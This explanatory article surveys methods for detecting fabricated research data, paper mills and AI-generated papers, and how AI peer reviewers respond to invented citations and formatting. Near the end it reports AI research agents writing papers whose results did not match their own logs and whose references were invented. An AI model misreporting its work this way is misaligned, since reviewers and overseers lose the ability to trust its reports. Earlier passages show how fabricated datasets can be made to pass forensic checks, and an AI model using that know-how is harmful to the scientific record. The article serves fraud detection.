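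Benford's law describes the first digits of quantities that range from tiny to huge, such as the populations of towns. It gives the probability that a number starts with the digit *d* as log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30% of numbers should start with 1. Almost all adult heights in centimetres start with 1, so even accurate measurements would fail a test based on this law.

### Trial groups that are too alike

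In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get which treatment, so the groups should differ slightly in characteristics such as age and weight before treatment begins. If each group has 50 patients and the standard deviation of age is 12 years, the average ages should usually differ by a year or more, and would be within three months of each other in only about 8% of trials. One match that close means little, but ten unrelated characteristics all matching that closely would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

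The anaesthetist John Carlisle turned this idea into a screening method. For each characteristic, he calculates the probability of a difference at least as large as the reported one. Across many honest trials, these p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many near 1 mean the groups are too similar, and too many near 0 mean they are too different. Heathers and colleagues credit a 2012 version with helping to confirm fraud by Yoshitaka Fujii, another anaesthetist, with more than 180 retracted papers.

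In *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling*, Carlisle (2017) applied the method to 5,087 trials from eight journals. He used 72,261 averages for 29,789 characteristics and calculated each p-value in three ways, according to Senn's *Fishing for fakes with Fisher* (2017). The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Data in dozens of clinical trials may have been 'deliberately falsified'* reported that more than 80 trials (about 1.6%) had extreme values.

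Carlisle's method can also flag trials for the "other reasons" in his title, such as mistakes in randomisation. One of the flagged trials was PREDIMED, a large Spanish study of the Mediterranean diet. Its investigators found that staff had sometimes put everyone in a household on the same diet, and at one site had assigned whole clinics rather than individuals. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted the paper in 2018 and published a corrected analysis. The method had correctly detected a problem with the randomisation, but a reader who concluded from the flag that patients had been invented would have been wrong.

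A labelling mistake can have the same effect. The standard error equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group's size. If a table for groups of 100 patients gives standard errors but calls them standard deviations, ordinary differences between the groups will look ten times too large. Heavy rounding and skewed data can also cause false alarms, and height and weight are too closely related to count as separate evidence. Carlisle's later paper, *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2020), also considered data on individual patients, which can reveal problems that don't show up in averages.

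### Datasets invented by GPT-4 and GPT-4o

In 2023, Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare showed that AI could invent the individual patients too. They used GPT-4 with a data analysis feature to produce results for a trial comparing two kinds of corneal transplant. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (2024) reports that the invented trial had 160 men and 140 women and favoured one of the operations. A real trial with 77 participants had found similar results for both.

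The biostatistician Jack Wilkinson and his colleague Zewen Lu examined the dataset at the request of the journal *Nature*. Many patients' names did not match their sex, and too many ages ended in 7 or 8. Patients' eye test results before surgery were also unrelated to their results afterwards.

Matthias Wjst, who writes the blog Science Surf, obtained the dataset and ran his own checks in *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?* It had no missing values, which he considered impossible in a real trial. It also included operations planned for weekends, an implausible number of 17-year-olds, and unevenly distributed second and third digits in two of the measurements. Wjst disagreed with one of Wilkinson and Lu's main objections, the missing correlation between eyesight before and after surgery, because he did not expect the two to be closely related. A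 missing correlation is evidence of fabrication only if real data should show one, and specialists may disagree about whether it should.

Wilkinson was not very worried, and said in Hanson's *AI's data fakery is 'scary', but the problem is already huge* that every GPT dataset he had seen would fail "even modest scrutiny" and that unskilled fakers would not know how to ask for better ones. Taloni replied, in effect, that they could learn. He had used a simple prompt, and a faker who noticed a flaw could ask the model to fix it.

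In November 2024, Taloni, Coco and colleagues, including Wjst, used GPT-4o to create 12 datasets for three fictional eye studies and checked them for signs of fabrication (*Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, 2025). The datasets failed 103 of 304 checks (33.9%). All 12 included mismatched names, weekend appointments and variables with almost no correlation between them, and nine had errors in calculating age. The team then gave a customised version of the model detailed instructions for avoiding such problems. The 12 datasets it created failed 14 of 304 checks (4.6%), and four passed as authentic.

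The eight datasets that did not pass offer limited reassurance, because genuine data can fail checks too. The team ran about 25 checks on each dataset. If each check wrongly flagged 5% of genuine datasets and their errors were unrelated, 72% of genuine datasets would fail at least one. Some checks, such as the one for weekend appointments, should be more reliable than that. But GPT-4o is now an old model, so a faker using a current one would probably need less help to do as well.

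### Scoring a table's words and digits separately

A newer approach uses one language model to look for tables that another has invented. In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) reasoned that a model can easily imitate the headings of a results table, because thousands of papers use similar ones, but that realistic results are harder to imitate. They collected 1,215 human-written papers on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, and generated 1,173 papers with invented results, 976 using GPT-4o and 197 using GPT-5.2.

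TAB-AUDIT makes two stripped-down copies of each table. One keeps the words and replaces every number with a placeholder. The other keeps only the numbers, written digit by digit. A separate model then scores how predictable each copy is, using a measure called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word or digit after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 5 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between five equally likely options. The mismatch score compares the two copies:

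*d* = perplexity of digits − perplexity of words

mismatch = sign(*d*) × log(1 + |*d*|)

If the perplexity were 12 for the digits and 5 for the words, *d* would be 7 and the mismatch would be log 8, or about 2.1. The logarithm stops a few extreme tables from dominating. Huang and colleagues expected invented tables to have higher scores because they would combine conventional words with unconventional digits.

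They combined this score with other features describing the table's shape, such as how many rows and columns it has, and its numbers. In human-written tables, about half the rows on average included a number close to the difference between two others, as happens when researchers report an improvement over an earlier method. In GPT-4o's tables, 24% did. GPT-4o also repeated values more often, and its columns were more likely to rise or fall steadily from top to bottom.

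Huang and colleagues measured performance by AUROC (also called AUC), the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random genuine paper. They also set a threshold meant to flag 5% of human-written papers and counted how many generated papers it caught.

| Features used | AUROC, GPT-4o papers | GPT-4o papers caught | AUROC, GPT-5.2 papers | GPT-5.2 papers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch score alone | 0.637–0.794 | 14–21% | not reported | not reported |
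| Table shape alone | 0.963 | 85% | not reported | not reported |
| Mismatch and three perplexity scores (GPT-2 as scorer) | 0.884 | 37% | 0.855 | 17% |
| All features | 0.987 | 93% | 0.883 | 22% |

The full detector caught 93% of the papers fabricated by GPT-4o but only 22% of those fabricated by GPT-5.2. Its AUROC fell much less, from 0.987 to 0.883. With 2% of all papers fabricated, about 26% of the papers it flagged would be fakes if the fakes resembled GPT-4o's, and about 8% if they resembled GPT-5.2's.

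The table also makes it unclear why the detector worked so well at first. Huang and colleagues call the mismatch their key feature, but on its own it did much worse than the shape of a paper's table. Most of the detector's success on GPT-4o papers could have come from recognising how that model lays out a table, a surface feature unrelated to whether the results are real. The test cannot rule this out because it included no papers in which AI had laid out genuine results.

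Three doctoral students in computer science did not do well either. They judged 50 tables, half of them generated, and achieved an AUC of 0.66, where guessing would give 0.5. Three volunteers are far too few to represent expert reviewers, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. The students also saw each table without the rest of the paper, so they could not check whether the text and the numbers agreed.

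Huang and colleagues then ran the detector on 1,469 papers from a leading language-processing conference, and it flagged 17 (1.2%). A 5% false-alarm rate would have produced about 73 flags even if every paper was genuine, so the rate was evidently lower on these papers. This is not surprising, since they had set the detector's threshold using only 51 human-written papers. They describe the flags as a way to choose papers for manual review, not as evidence of misconduct.

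### When a faker simulates the data first

Most of these tests work because fakers invent the summary statistics directly. A faker who uses software to simulate individual answers, then calculates the summary from them, will pass the arithmetic checks. The average of 28 simulated whole numbers is always a whole number divided by 28, so GRIM cannot flag it. GRIMMER fails for a similar reason. SPRITE cannot find a contradiction because a matching dataset exists, though it may still show that the answers have a strange distribution. Statcheck will not flag p-values that software has calculated correctly from the simulated data.

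Passing statcheck could even be slightly suspicious. About half of the psychology papers that Nuijten and colleagues checked contained an inconsistency, mostly, it seems safe to assume, because honest people make mistakes. If 2% of papers were simulated and none of those contained an inconsistency, a clean result would raise the probability that a paper was fabricated from 2% to 3.9%. (No editor should act on this, since careful authors also get clean results.)

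Carlisle's test also fails if the software assigns the simulated patients to groups at random, because the groups will then differ by about as much as chance predicts. Digit tests usually fail as well, but simulated data can still have unrealistic digits, as when GPT-4 generated too many ages ending in 7 and 8. Nobody knows how TAB-AUDIT would perform on simulated data, because Huang and colleagues tested it on tables whose numbers a model had written directly.

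The relationships between variables are harder to simulate. A dataset with 20 variables has 190 pairs, and a specialist may know roughly how many of them should be related. Most of the faults in GPT-4's invented trial involved these relationships or practical details such as weekend surgery. Specialists needed the individual records to find them, since a table of averages would have revealed few. Even the full records may not be enough, because four GPT-4o datasets passed every check. The remaining option is to trace the numbers to the log files or instruments that supposedly produced them.

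## Finding paper mills through patterns across many papers

A simulated dataset can pass every check on its own numbers. But a business that sells papers has to write many of them, submit them and get them accepted, which leaves patterns that an editor can see only by comparing papers.

### How a paper mill works

Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) describe how paper mills produce and sell papers in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*. A mill's writers start from a template of ready-made sentences, change the gene, drug or disease, and add invented data and sometimes old images. The mill then sells places on the author list to researchers who may never have met. It may send the manuscript to several journals at once, and probably favours journals that have accepted its papers before. The price can depend on the journal's impact factor,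 a measure of how many citations its articles receive. One Russian mill sold papers to more than 800 scholars in at least 39 countries.

Editors and reviewers have trouble spotting these papers because mills spread them across journals and readers usually examine them one at a time, as BMJ Future Health (2026) points out. JMIR's series on scientific fraud describes a mill called the Pharmakon Neuroscience Research Network, which placed 120 fake papers in 56 journals over ten years. That is about two papers per journal, too few for most editors to notice anything.

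| Pattern across papers | Why a mill produces it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared templates | Writers change only the gene or disease | Standard methods; honest authors imitating a published paper |
| The same wrong reagents | Writers copy the reagent list along with the text | Laboratories copy mistakes from each other |
| Unlikely co-authors | Strangers buy places on one paper | Large international projects |
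| Linked email accounts | One person handles many customers' submissions | A shared office account |
| Bursts of submissions | The mill sends out a batch | A new public dataset or a special issue |
| Cooperative editors | An editor helps the mill | A small field where the same people write and edit |

Each pattern is weak evidence alone, but several together are much harder to explain as coincidence. This would be the case if forty papers from unconnected hospitals shared the same unusual wording and were submitted in the same fortnight.

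### Checking gene sequences

Seek & Blastn, a program by Cyril Labbé, Jennifer Byrne and their colleagues, checks the reagents described in papers about human genes. Such papers often list short pieces of DNA or RNA as strings of letters. A piece used to measure a gene or switch it off should match that gene. A "non-targeting" control should match no human gene.

The program extracts each sequence and its stated target from the paper. It then searches for the sequence in a database of known genes with blastn, a standard search tool, and compares the result with the stated target. A person checks any mismatch, because the software can misread a sequence or fail to recognise a gene's alternative name.

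A reader could not tell by eye which gene a sequence matches, but a sequence of 20 letters is unlikely to match the human genome by chance. There are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible strings of that length, and the genome contains at most about 6 billion of them, counting both strands. A random string therefore has roughly a 0.6% chance of matching anywhere. If a reagent that supposedly switches off one gene matches only a different gene, a typing error is unlikely to be the reason, and the experiment could not have worked as described.

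A wrong sequence in one paper may only mean that someone copied the wrong line from a list, and Scancar and colleagues note that genuine research contains such errors too. The same wrong sequence in papers by unrelated authors is better evidence of a common source. A mill can avoid the error by looking up the right sequence, but only if its writers know they need to check.

### From submission to a human decision

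Publishers now look for several of these patterns before peer review. STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), a report for the main trade association of scientific publishers, describes the usual stages of checking. When a manuscript arrives, software checks its text, images and references, checks the authors' email addresses and identity numbers, and looks for signs of coordination with other submissions. During peer review, staff look for manipulated reviews. Before telling authors their paper is accepted, staff check that the review was substantive and examine what changed in revision. After publication, they follow up complaints from readers.

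Wiley built one such system after retracting thousands of papers from its Hindawi journals. NISO's *Wiley Announces Pilot of AI-powered Papermill Detection Service* (2024) lists six tools:

- a comparison with known mill papers
- a search for tortured phrases
- a check for irregular publishing patterns by the authors
- verification of the authors' identities
- a detector of AI-generated content
- a check that the paper suits the journal

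In the pilot, the service flagged 10% to 13% of about 10,000 monthly submissions to more than 270 journals, according to Retraction Watch's *Up to one in seven submissions to hundreds of Wiley journals flagged*. The journals rejected 600 to 1,000 papers a month before peer review. If all the rejected papers were among those flagged, up to 700 flagged papers a month still went to reviewers. Some flags were presumably false alarms, but Wiley gave no error rate in its announcement. The rejected papers were not necessarily all fake either, since an editor might turn down an honest paper that the last tool had found unsuitable for the journal.

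The service has since grown. Research Information's *1,000 journals now operating on Wiley’s Research Exchange Platform* describes 25 checks that together take less than ten minutes. Wiley has also added Imagetwin's search for reused images.

A publisher cannot see what authors have sent to its competitors. The STM Integrity Hub, which STM launched in 2022, compares manuscripts under consideration at different publishers. Chemistry World reported that publishers using the Hub estimated that about half of the duplicate submissions were probably from mills. By that estimate, an editor who treated every duplicate as a mill paper would be wrong about half the time, perhaps because some honest authors are impatient and submit to two journals at once.

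The Hub screened more than 20,000 submissions a month in May 2024, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Research Integrity Hub* (2024). STM (2025) reported 125,000 a month in September 2025, and STM (2026) reported 200,000 in June 2026. Both STM documents put the number of suspected mill papers intercepted at about 1,000 a month, so the reported share fell from 0.8% to 0.5%. Publishers that joined later may receive fewer fakes, or the Hub may be missing more. The 1,000 figure may also be out of date, since the 2026 document still dates its data to September 2025. AIP Publishing describes the interceptions as estimates by the publishers themselves.

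At both Wiley and the Hub, staff make the final decision after weighing the software's flags, and they may ask the authors for an explanation or data. STM concedes that managing false positives "remains an area for further development". Publishers keep the details of their checks secret, which is a sensible precaution against mills but makes it hard for outsiders, including honest authors, to tell how often the checks are wrong.

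### A classifier trained on retracted papers

Scancar and colleagues published much more about their own screening tool, which flagged more than 250,000 cancer papers. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, using the titles and abstracts of 2,202 cancer papers that Retraction Watch had tagged as mill products and 2,202 presumed genuine papers. They set aside about 30% of these for tuning and testing.

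Because a random sample might have included undetected fakes, they took a third of the genuine papers from Sweden, Finland and Norway, and another third from four prestigious journals. They also included 600 highly cited Taiwanese papers and 101 papers by Chinese teams in the same prestigious journals, so that the model would not simply learn to recognise Chinese authors' English.

The software splits each abstract into sentences and gives every sentence a probability of coming from a mill paper. The paper's score is the average of these probabilities. Scancar and colleagues chose a threshold to keep false alarms low, then tested the software on papers they had not used to develop it.

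| Test set | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction Watch papers and controls | 87% (239 of 276) | 96% (263 of 275) |
| Papers listed by image sleuths, with new controls | 87% (2,698 of 3,094) | 99% (3,073 of 3,100) |

Overall accuracy was 91% in the first test and 93% in the second. The model flagged 9.87% of the cancer papers it screened, published from 1999 to 2024. The flagged share rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s, and passed 10% even in the most-cited tenth of journals.

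A flag means only that a title and abstract resemble those of retracted papers. Scancar and colleagues calculate that if 10% of cancer papers came from mills, about 70% of the flags would be right. The small difference in specificity between the two tests greatly changes such estimates. Combined with the share of papers flagged, the first test's error rates imply that 6.7% of the papers came from mills and that 59% of the flags were right. The second test's error rates imply that 10.4% of the papers came from mills and that 92% of the flags were right.

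Even that range depends on the model recognizing ordinary genuine papers as easily as it recognized the controls. An abstract from *Cell* or a Norwegian cancer registry may look very different from one for a routine laboratory study at a provincial hospital, whether or not that study is genuine. The model flagged 36% of cancer papers from China and 2% of those from the United States, so the error rate for honest Chinese authors matters, but the study had few papers with which to measure it.

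Scancar and colleagues were somewhat reassured about bias against Chinese papers because 90% of the mill papers the model failed to flag had a first author in China, compared with 47% of all papers in the two tests. But half of the test papers were controls, few of them Chinese, so about 90% of the mill papers were probably Chinese too. A model that treated mill papers from every country alike would have produced much the same figure. False alarms would be better evidence about bias, but the tests included so few Chinese controls that the model had little chance to raise any on them.

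The labels also limit what the model can detect. A paper gets the "paper mill" tag only after a publisher has investigated and retracted it and Retraction Watch's staff have interpreted the notice. The model therefore learns to recognise mills that publishers have already caught, and its 87% sensitivity applies to papers like theirs. A mill with a different template could escape both the original investigators and the model. The model may have such blind spots even among known cases, since papers from 2014 and 2015 made up 25% of its misses but only 8% of the test papers.

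In a more encouraging check, the model flagged 72% of 873 cancer papers in which other researchers had found suspicious gene sequences or cell lines, although it had not been given any of that information. Some of those papers may contain honest mistakes, so the 72% does not measure the model's sensitivity, but the overlap suggests that the wording it flags and the faulty reagents often have the same origin.

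Three journals are trying out the classifier. Their editors never reject a paper on its score alone, and they do not tell authors when a paper is flagged, in case mills learn from it.

### Editors and brokers

A mill can rewrite its abstracts more easily than it can find new editors who will accept its papers. Richardson, Hong and colleagues, in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (2025), looked for such editors at *PLOS ONE*, a large journal that names the editor responsible for each paper.

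Richardson and colleagues asked whether an editor had accepted more papers that were later retracted than chance would explain, given the retraction rate in each year. Suppose an editor accepts 100 papers, and journals eventually retract 0.25% of papers from that period. The probability that five or more of the editor's papers are retracted is about 6 in a million. Even among the 18,329 editors at *PLOS ONE*, chance would rarely produce one such record. They also counted papers that had drawn comments on PubPeer, where most comments report problems, and corrected for the number of editors they tested.

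They identified 45 editors, or 0.25% of the total, who had handled 1.3% of the journal's papers but 30.2% of its 702 retractions. About 6% of the papers these editors handled were retracted, compared with under 0.2% for all other editors. Some of this gap is due to the selection method, because a high number of retractions was one way to be identified. A journal that finds one bad paper may also check the same editor's other papers, which would lead to more retractions.

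Twenty-five of the 45 editors had also written papers that *PLOS ONE* retracted. From 2020 to 2023, one group of editors in four countries sent most of their own submissions to each other. The journal has retracted more than half of the papers that the group accepted, with almost identical notices citing concerns about authorship, competing interests and peer review. Richardson and colleagues could not tell whether a commercial mill was involved or the editors were simply doing each other favours.

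Brokers, who connect paper producers with journals, leave a different pattern. A company called ARDA lists journals in which it guarantees publication, and its list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. Scopus, a major index of research, later dropped 33% of the indexed journals that ARDA had listed in 2020, compared with 0.5% of all its active journals. ARDA then removed a group of the dropped journals from its site and added new ones. Journals listed by ARDA also published papers far outside their subjects, including one on roasting hazelnuts in a journal about HIV/AIDS care.

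Author lists were less informative. About 10% of the papers in five of ARDA's journals had authors from more than one country, as one would expect if strangers were buying authorship, although other researchers had suggested that mill papers lack international collaboration. Because both local and improbably international teams can look suspicious, nationality is a poor signal by itself.

### How common mill papers are

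Estimates of prevalence differ widely, partly because they count different things.

| Estimate | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | Works published in 2022, in all fields | GIJN |
| 3% | Published papers in biology and medicine | Scancar and colleagues, from earlier work |
| 9.87% | Cancer papers that resemble retracted mill papers | Scancar and colleagues |
| 10–13% | Submissions flagged in Wiley's pilot | Retraction Watch |
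| 2–46% | Suspect submissions, depending on the journal | GIJN |

GIJN reported that the last range comes from an analysis of 53,000 submissions to six publishers. Submissions should contain a higher share of fakes than published papers, since journals reject some of the fakes. A fake that a mill sends to five journals also counts five times. The first figure is an estimate for papers that readers might encounter, but it comes from a company that sells detection tools, and nobody has an independent count to check it against.

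Richardson and colleagues estimate that the number of suspected mill papers has doubled every 1.5 years, while the whole literature has taken 15 years to double. They acknowledge that the growth in suspected papers may reflect sleuths searching harder. Even so, retractions are not keeping up. Journals had retracted 28.7% of the suspected mill papers that the researchers could trace in a large publication index.

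Retraction rates also vary between neighbouring subjects. In studies of microRNAs (short molecules that regulate genes) and cancer, retractions peaked at about 4% of papers, compared with about 0.1% for the gene-editing method CRISPR-Cas9. Journals corrected papers in both fields at similar rates, so closer scrutiny of one field probably does not explain the difference.

### Worthless papers from real data

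A paper mill can also use real data. The US government's National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) has examined thousands of Americans in each two-year cycle and publishes the results for anyone to analyse. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found 341 papers that each used the survey to link one factor to one health condition. An average of four appeared each year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

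These papers can pass most of the checks in earlier sections because the people in the survey exist, the measurements are genuine and software calculates the p-values correctly. The risk is selective reporting, since a survey with hundreds of variables offers a huge number of pairs to test.

Twenty-eight of the papers reported different links with depression. Suchak and colleagues asked how many would remain significant if one team had tested all 28 and corrected for doing so. They used a strict method called Benjamini–Yekutieli, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and adjusts each one:

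adjusted p = p × 28 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/28) ÷ rank

The sum in brackets is about 3.93. The paper on muscle mass had a p-value of 0.008 and tied for 15th place, so its adjusted value is 0.008 × 28 × 3.93 ÷ 15, or 0.059, which is no longer significant. The full method also ensures that a smaller p-value never has a larger adjusted value. Only 13 of the 28 links remained significant after adjustment.

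That number depends heavily on the method. Under the milder and more common Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which leaves out the sum in brackets, all 28 links would remain significant because every original p-value was below 0.05. But these are only the published links. If authors tested hundreds of others without reporting them, even the strict correction is too lenient.

The choice of survey years is also suspicious. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, only four used all the years available. Two of the 14 linked the measure to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although data existed from 1999 to 2020. Authors can have good reasons for leaving years out, but if they give none, readers cannot rule out that they tried several periods and kept the one that gave the result they wanted.

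This evidence does not prove that mills wrote the papers. A small group of researchers with a script could have produced many of them. Editors do not need to settle the question, because they can hold mills and honest authors who rushed their work to the same requirements. One publisher that STM interviewed responded to a surge of papers based on public datasets by setting validation requirements and rejecting, before peer review, submissions that did not meet them.

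### What generative AI removes and what it leaves

Mills used to repeat wording because writing fresh text for every customer was expensive, but it is now cheap. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, used ChatGPT 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 4o to produce one reworded paper each from published NHANES studies. Each paper took about two hours, including manual corrections. When they were run through a leading plagiarism checker, no single source matched more than 5% of any paper, a level publishers usually treat as harmless. Three papers are too few to estimate a failure rate, but newer models would probably make the task easier.

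Image generators also let mills avoid reusing pictures across papers. A classifier like the one for cancer papers may detect fewer mill papers as mills abandon old templates. The share of papers the cancer classifier flagged dipped slightly after 2022, and Scancar and colleagues list a move to AI-written text as one possible reason, along with publishers' countermeasures and delays in indexing.

Rewording a paper does not change its research question, so an editor could use an ordinary literature search to find other papers that ask the same one. Maupin and colleagues searched titles for papers that linked the same factor to the same condition in the same survey, and found 411 that duplicated one another. The number of duplicates rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of papers using the survey only doubled. Six papers in one year linked the same diet and lifestyle score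 to chronic kidney disease.

Even with generative AI, a paper mill still has to advertise, find authors who need a publication, submit under somebody's name and get past an editor. AI can help with the correspondence, but it can't make a customer's publishing record plausible or provide a cooperative editor who has a clean history. Patterns in who submits, where and to whom should therefore stay useful for detection longer than patterns in wording, at least for mills that sell guaranteed publication.

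Looking for patterns across many papers will be less useful against people who no longer need mills. A researcher can now fabricate a single paper with a chatbot and submit it from a real university account to an honest editor. Because that paper isn't part of a batch, comparing it with thousands of others may reveal nothing.

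## What AI reviewers miss when they read only the finished paper

Somebody has to read a paper closely to catch a one-off fabrication, and that reader is increasingly a language model. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that AAAI, a large AI conference, gave every paper in its 2026 main track one clearly labelled AI review. Human reviewers also use AI on their own initiative. An AI detector classified about 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated, according to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026). Publishers disagree about whether reviewers may use AI. The *Journal of Finance* lets referees draft reports with AI if they check the facts, while Elsevier forbids reviewers from uploading any part of a manuscript to an AI tool.

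### What a manuscript can and cannot tell a reviewer

An AI reviewer is a language model, alone or with tools, that reads a research paper and scores or criticises it. In the simplest setup, it receives the manuscript and an instruction, which may be one sentence or several hundred lines, and returns a list of strengths and weaknesses, often with a score. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public website, scores papers from 0 to 10 on ICLR's scale.

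Suppose two research groups submit identical manuscripts, but only one group ran the experiment. A reviewer who sees only the manuscripts, whether human or AI, has no basis for scoring them differently, however clever the reviewer is. The reviewer can detect the fabrication only if the manuscript contains a mistake, as in Bohannon's lichen paper, where the graph contradicted the main claim. Otherwise the score depends on things the author chose, such as how important the problem sounds, how thorough the experiments seem and how frankly the author admits their limits.

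AI reviewers may also judge what they can see too generously. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* found that AI reviews could score well on overall quality measures and still be vague, overly positive and poorly tied to evidence in the manuscript.

### Invented citations and tidy formatting

Researchers have mostly studied surface cues on a simpler task, in which a language model judges which of two short answers is better. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, added an invented citation to one answer and counted how often six models changed their verdicts. They also repeated the original question, because models sometimes change a verdict by chance. The citation strongly affected ChatGPT, which changed 34% of its verdicts, compared with 9% on a plain repeat. It had a smaller effect on Claude 3.5 (14% compared with 9%) and hardly affected GPT-4 Turbo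 (15% compared with 14%).

Two years later, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that most citations in the data released with that study belonged to other questions, apparently because of a mix-up. They generated new citations and reran the test in October 2026. The five newest language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, reacted to invented citations no less strongly than two models from 2024 did.

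They also tested eight decision models, such as Jev and Perplexity Decider, which return a probability for each answer instead of writing text. These models rated answers lower when they included citations. The typical decision model chose the better answer 66% of the time when neither answer had a citation. That rose to 81% when the worse answer had an invented citation, and fell to 41% when the better answer had one.

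The models may have had good reason to mark these answers down, since some of the citations were absurd. One quoted Nelson Mandela, in a 1994 interview, on the last step in a bird's development. Lukassen and colleagues point out that only a test with real citations could show whether the models were penalising dubious citations or any citations at all.

More natural citations can still mislead a judge. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model work invented studies, institutions and scholarly jargon into wrong answers, and left the correct answers plain. In a separate test, they added equations, headings and labels to wrong answers. The table shows how often each judge still chose the correct answer in the 500 cases of each test.

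| Judge | Wrong answer has invented authority | The same, after a warning about such cues | Wrong answer has professional formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 97.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 91.2% |

Hard questions, rather than the citations, probably account for few of these errors, because Claude was right 99.0% of the time on questions from the same collection when the wrong answer was only written more confidently than the right one.

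Warning Claude before it made a judgement worked better than asking it to review the judgement afterwards. When Yin and colleagues asked Claude to check its own verdicts for bias, it corrected 28 of its 106 mistakes, compared with 62 when they warned it in advance. In its reviews, Claude typically recognised that the citation was fake and the claim was false, but still classed its original verdict as unbiased.

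The formatting results that look reassuring apply to cases where one answer is wrong. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested pairs with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, bullet points and similar formatting. It measured bias as the share of verdicts for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge always chose the formatted version. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.68 and GPT-4o scored 0.10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five AI judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time.

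A judge can therefore reject a well-formatted wrong answer and still use formatting to break a tie. He also tested older models than Yin and colleagues did, which may explain part of the difference. Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2024 study that had already found that fake references and rich formatting swayed both human and AI judges.

All these tests used short answers, and most had a known right answer. Reviewing a research paper is more like the tie, because many competent papers fall close to a conference's acceptance threshold and nobody can look up which ones should be accepted.

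### 117 papers, with and without the files

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on whole papers and kept the code and logs behind each one. Their system, ResearchArena, gave three AI agents 13 computer science topics, from compiler design to computer vision. Each agent tried every topic three times, choosing an idea, running experiments and writing a paper with only light guidance. This produced 117 papers for about $9 each.

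The Stanford Agentic Reviewer first scored the papers from the manuscripts alone. Then all three agents reviewed every paper with read-only access to its code, logs and results, and with instructions to compare the numbers and look up the references. Finally, two of the researchers inspected each paper and its files.

| Papers | Average score, manuscript alone | Average score, files open | Results or settings that did not match the files | Invented or incorrect references |
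|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |
| ICLR 2025, accepted | 5.59 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| ICLR 2025, rejected | 5.34 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

On the manuscripts alone, Claude Code's papers scored slightly higher than the average human submission to ICLR, which would score 5.42 after allowing for the conference's 32% acceptance rate. But the Stanford tool was poor at telling good human papers from bad ones. On average, it scored accepted papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, while the conference's human reviewers scored them 1.52 points higher. If the tool's scores follow a bell curve, a random accepted paper would outscore a random rejected one only about 60% of the time.

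The comparison favors the human reviewers because ICLR bases its decisions largely on their scores, which almost guarantees a large gap between their scores for accepted and rejected papers. A fairer test would use a second panel of human reviewers who had no part in the decisions. Even so, a gap of 0.25 is small for a tool meant to predict those decisions.

The tool's written comments were less favorable to the AI papers than its scores were. Judged by average score alone, Claude Code's papers looked as good as the human ones. But Zhang and colleagues also read every report and classified it as recommending acceptance or not. By that measure, the tool would have accepted 76% of the human papers that had been accepted, 52% of the human papers that had been rejected and 41% of Claude Code's papers.

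When reviewers could open the files, scores fell by 0.85 points for papers written by Claude Code, 0.42 for those by Codex and 0.86 for those by Kimi Code. Zhang and colleagues changed the reviewers at the same time, so these drops don't show how much difference the files made. The new reviewers varied greatly in strictness. Across the same 117 papers, Codex gave an average score of 2.89, Claude Code 3.95 and Kimi Code 5.69. The average from the manuscripts alone was 4.87, so if Kimi Code had been the only new reviewer, opening the files would have seemed to raise scores. To isolate the effect of the files, the same reviewer would have to score each paper with and without them.

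Comparisons between the authoring agents are more reliable, because the same three reviewers read everything. Claude Code's lead over Codex shrank from 0.52 points to 0.09 once reviewers could see the files. That fits the human inspection, which found mismatches in about 12 of Claude Code's 39 papers and only two of Codex's. Codex had fewer mismatches partly because it attempted less. It openly described many of its papers as pilot studies, and the researchers judged 41% of them too small to support much of a conclusion.

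The manuscript-only scores had some value, since they ranked Kimi Code, the worst offender, last. However, Kimi Code's papers were also the shortest and averaged fewer than one figure each, compared with nearly five for Claude Code. Their low scores may have been due to how thin they looked rather than to their false content.

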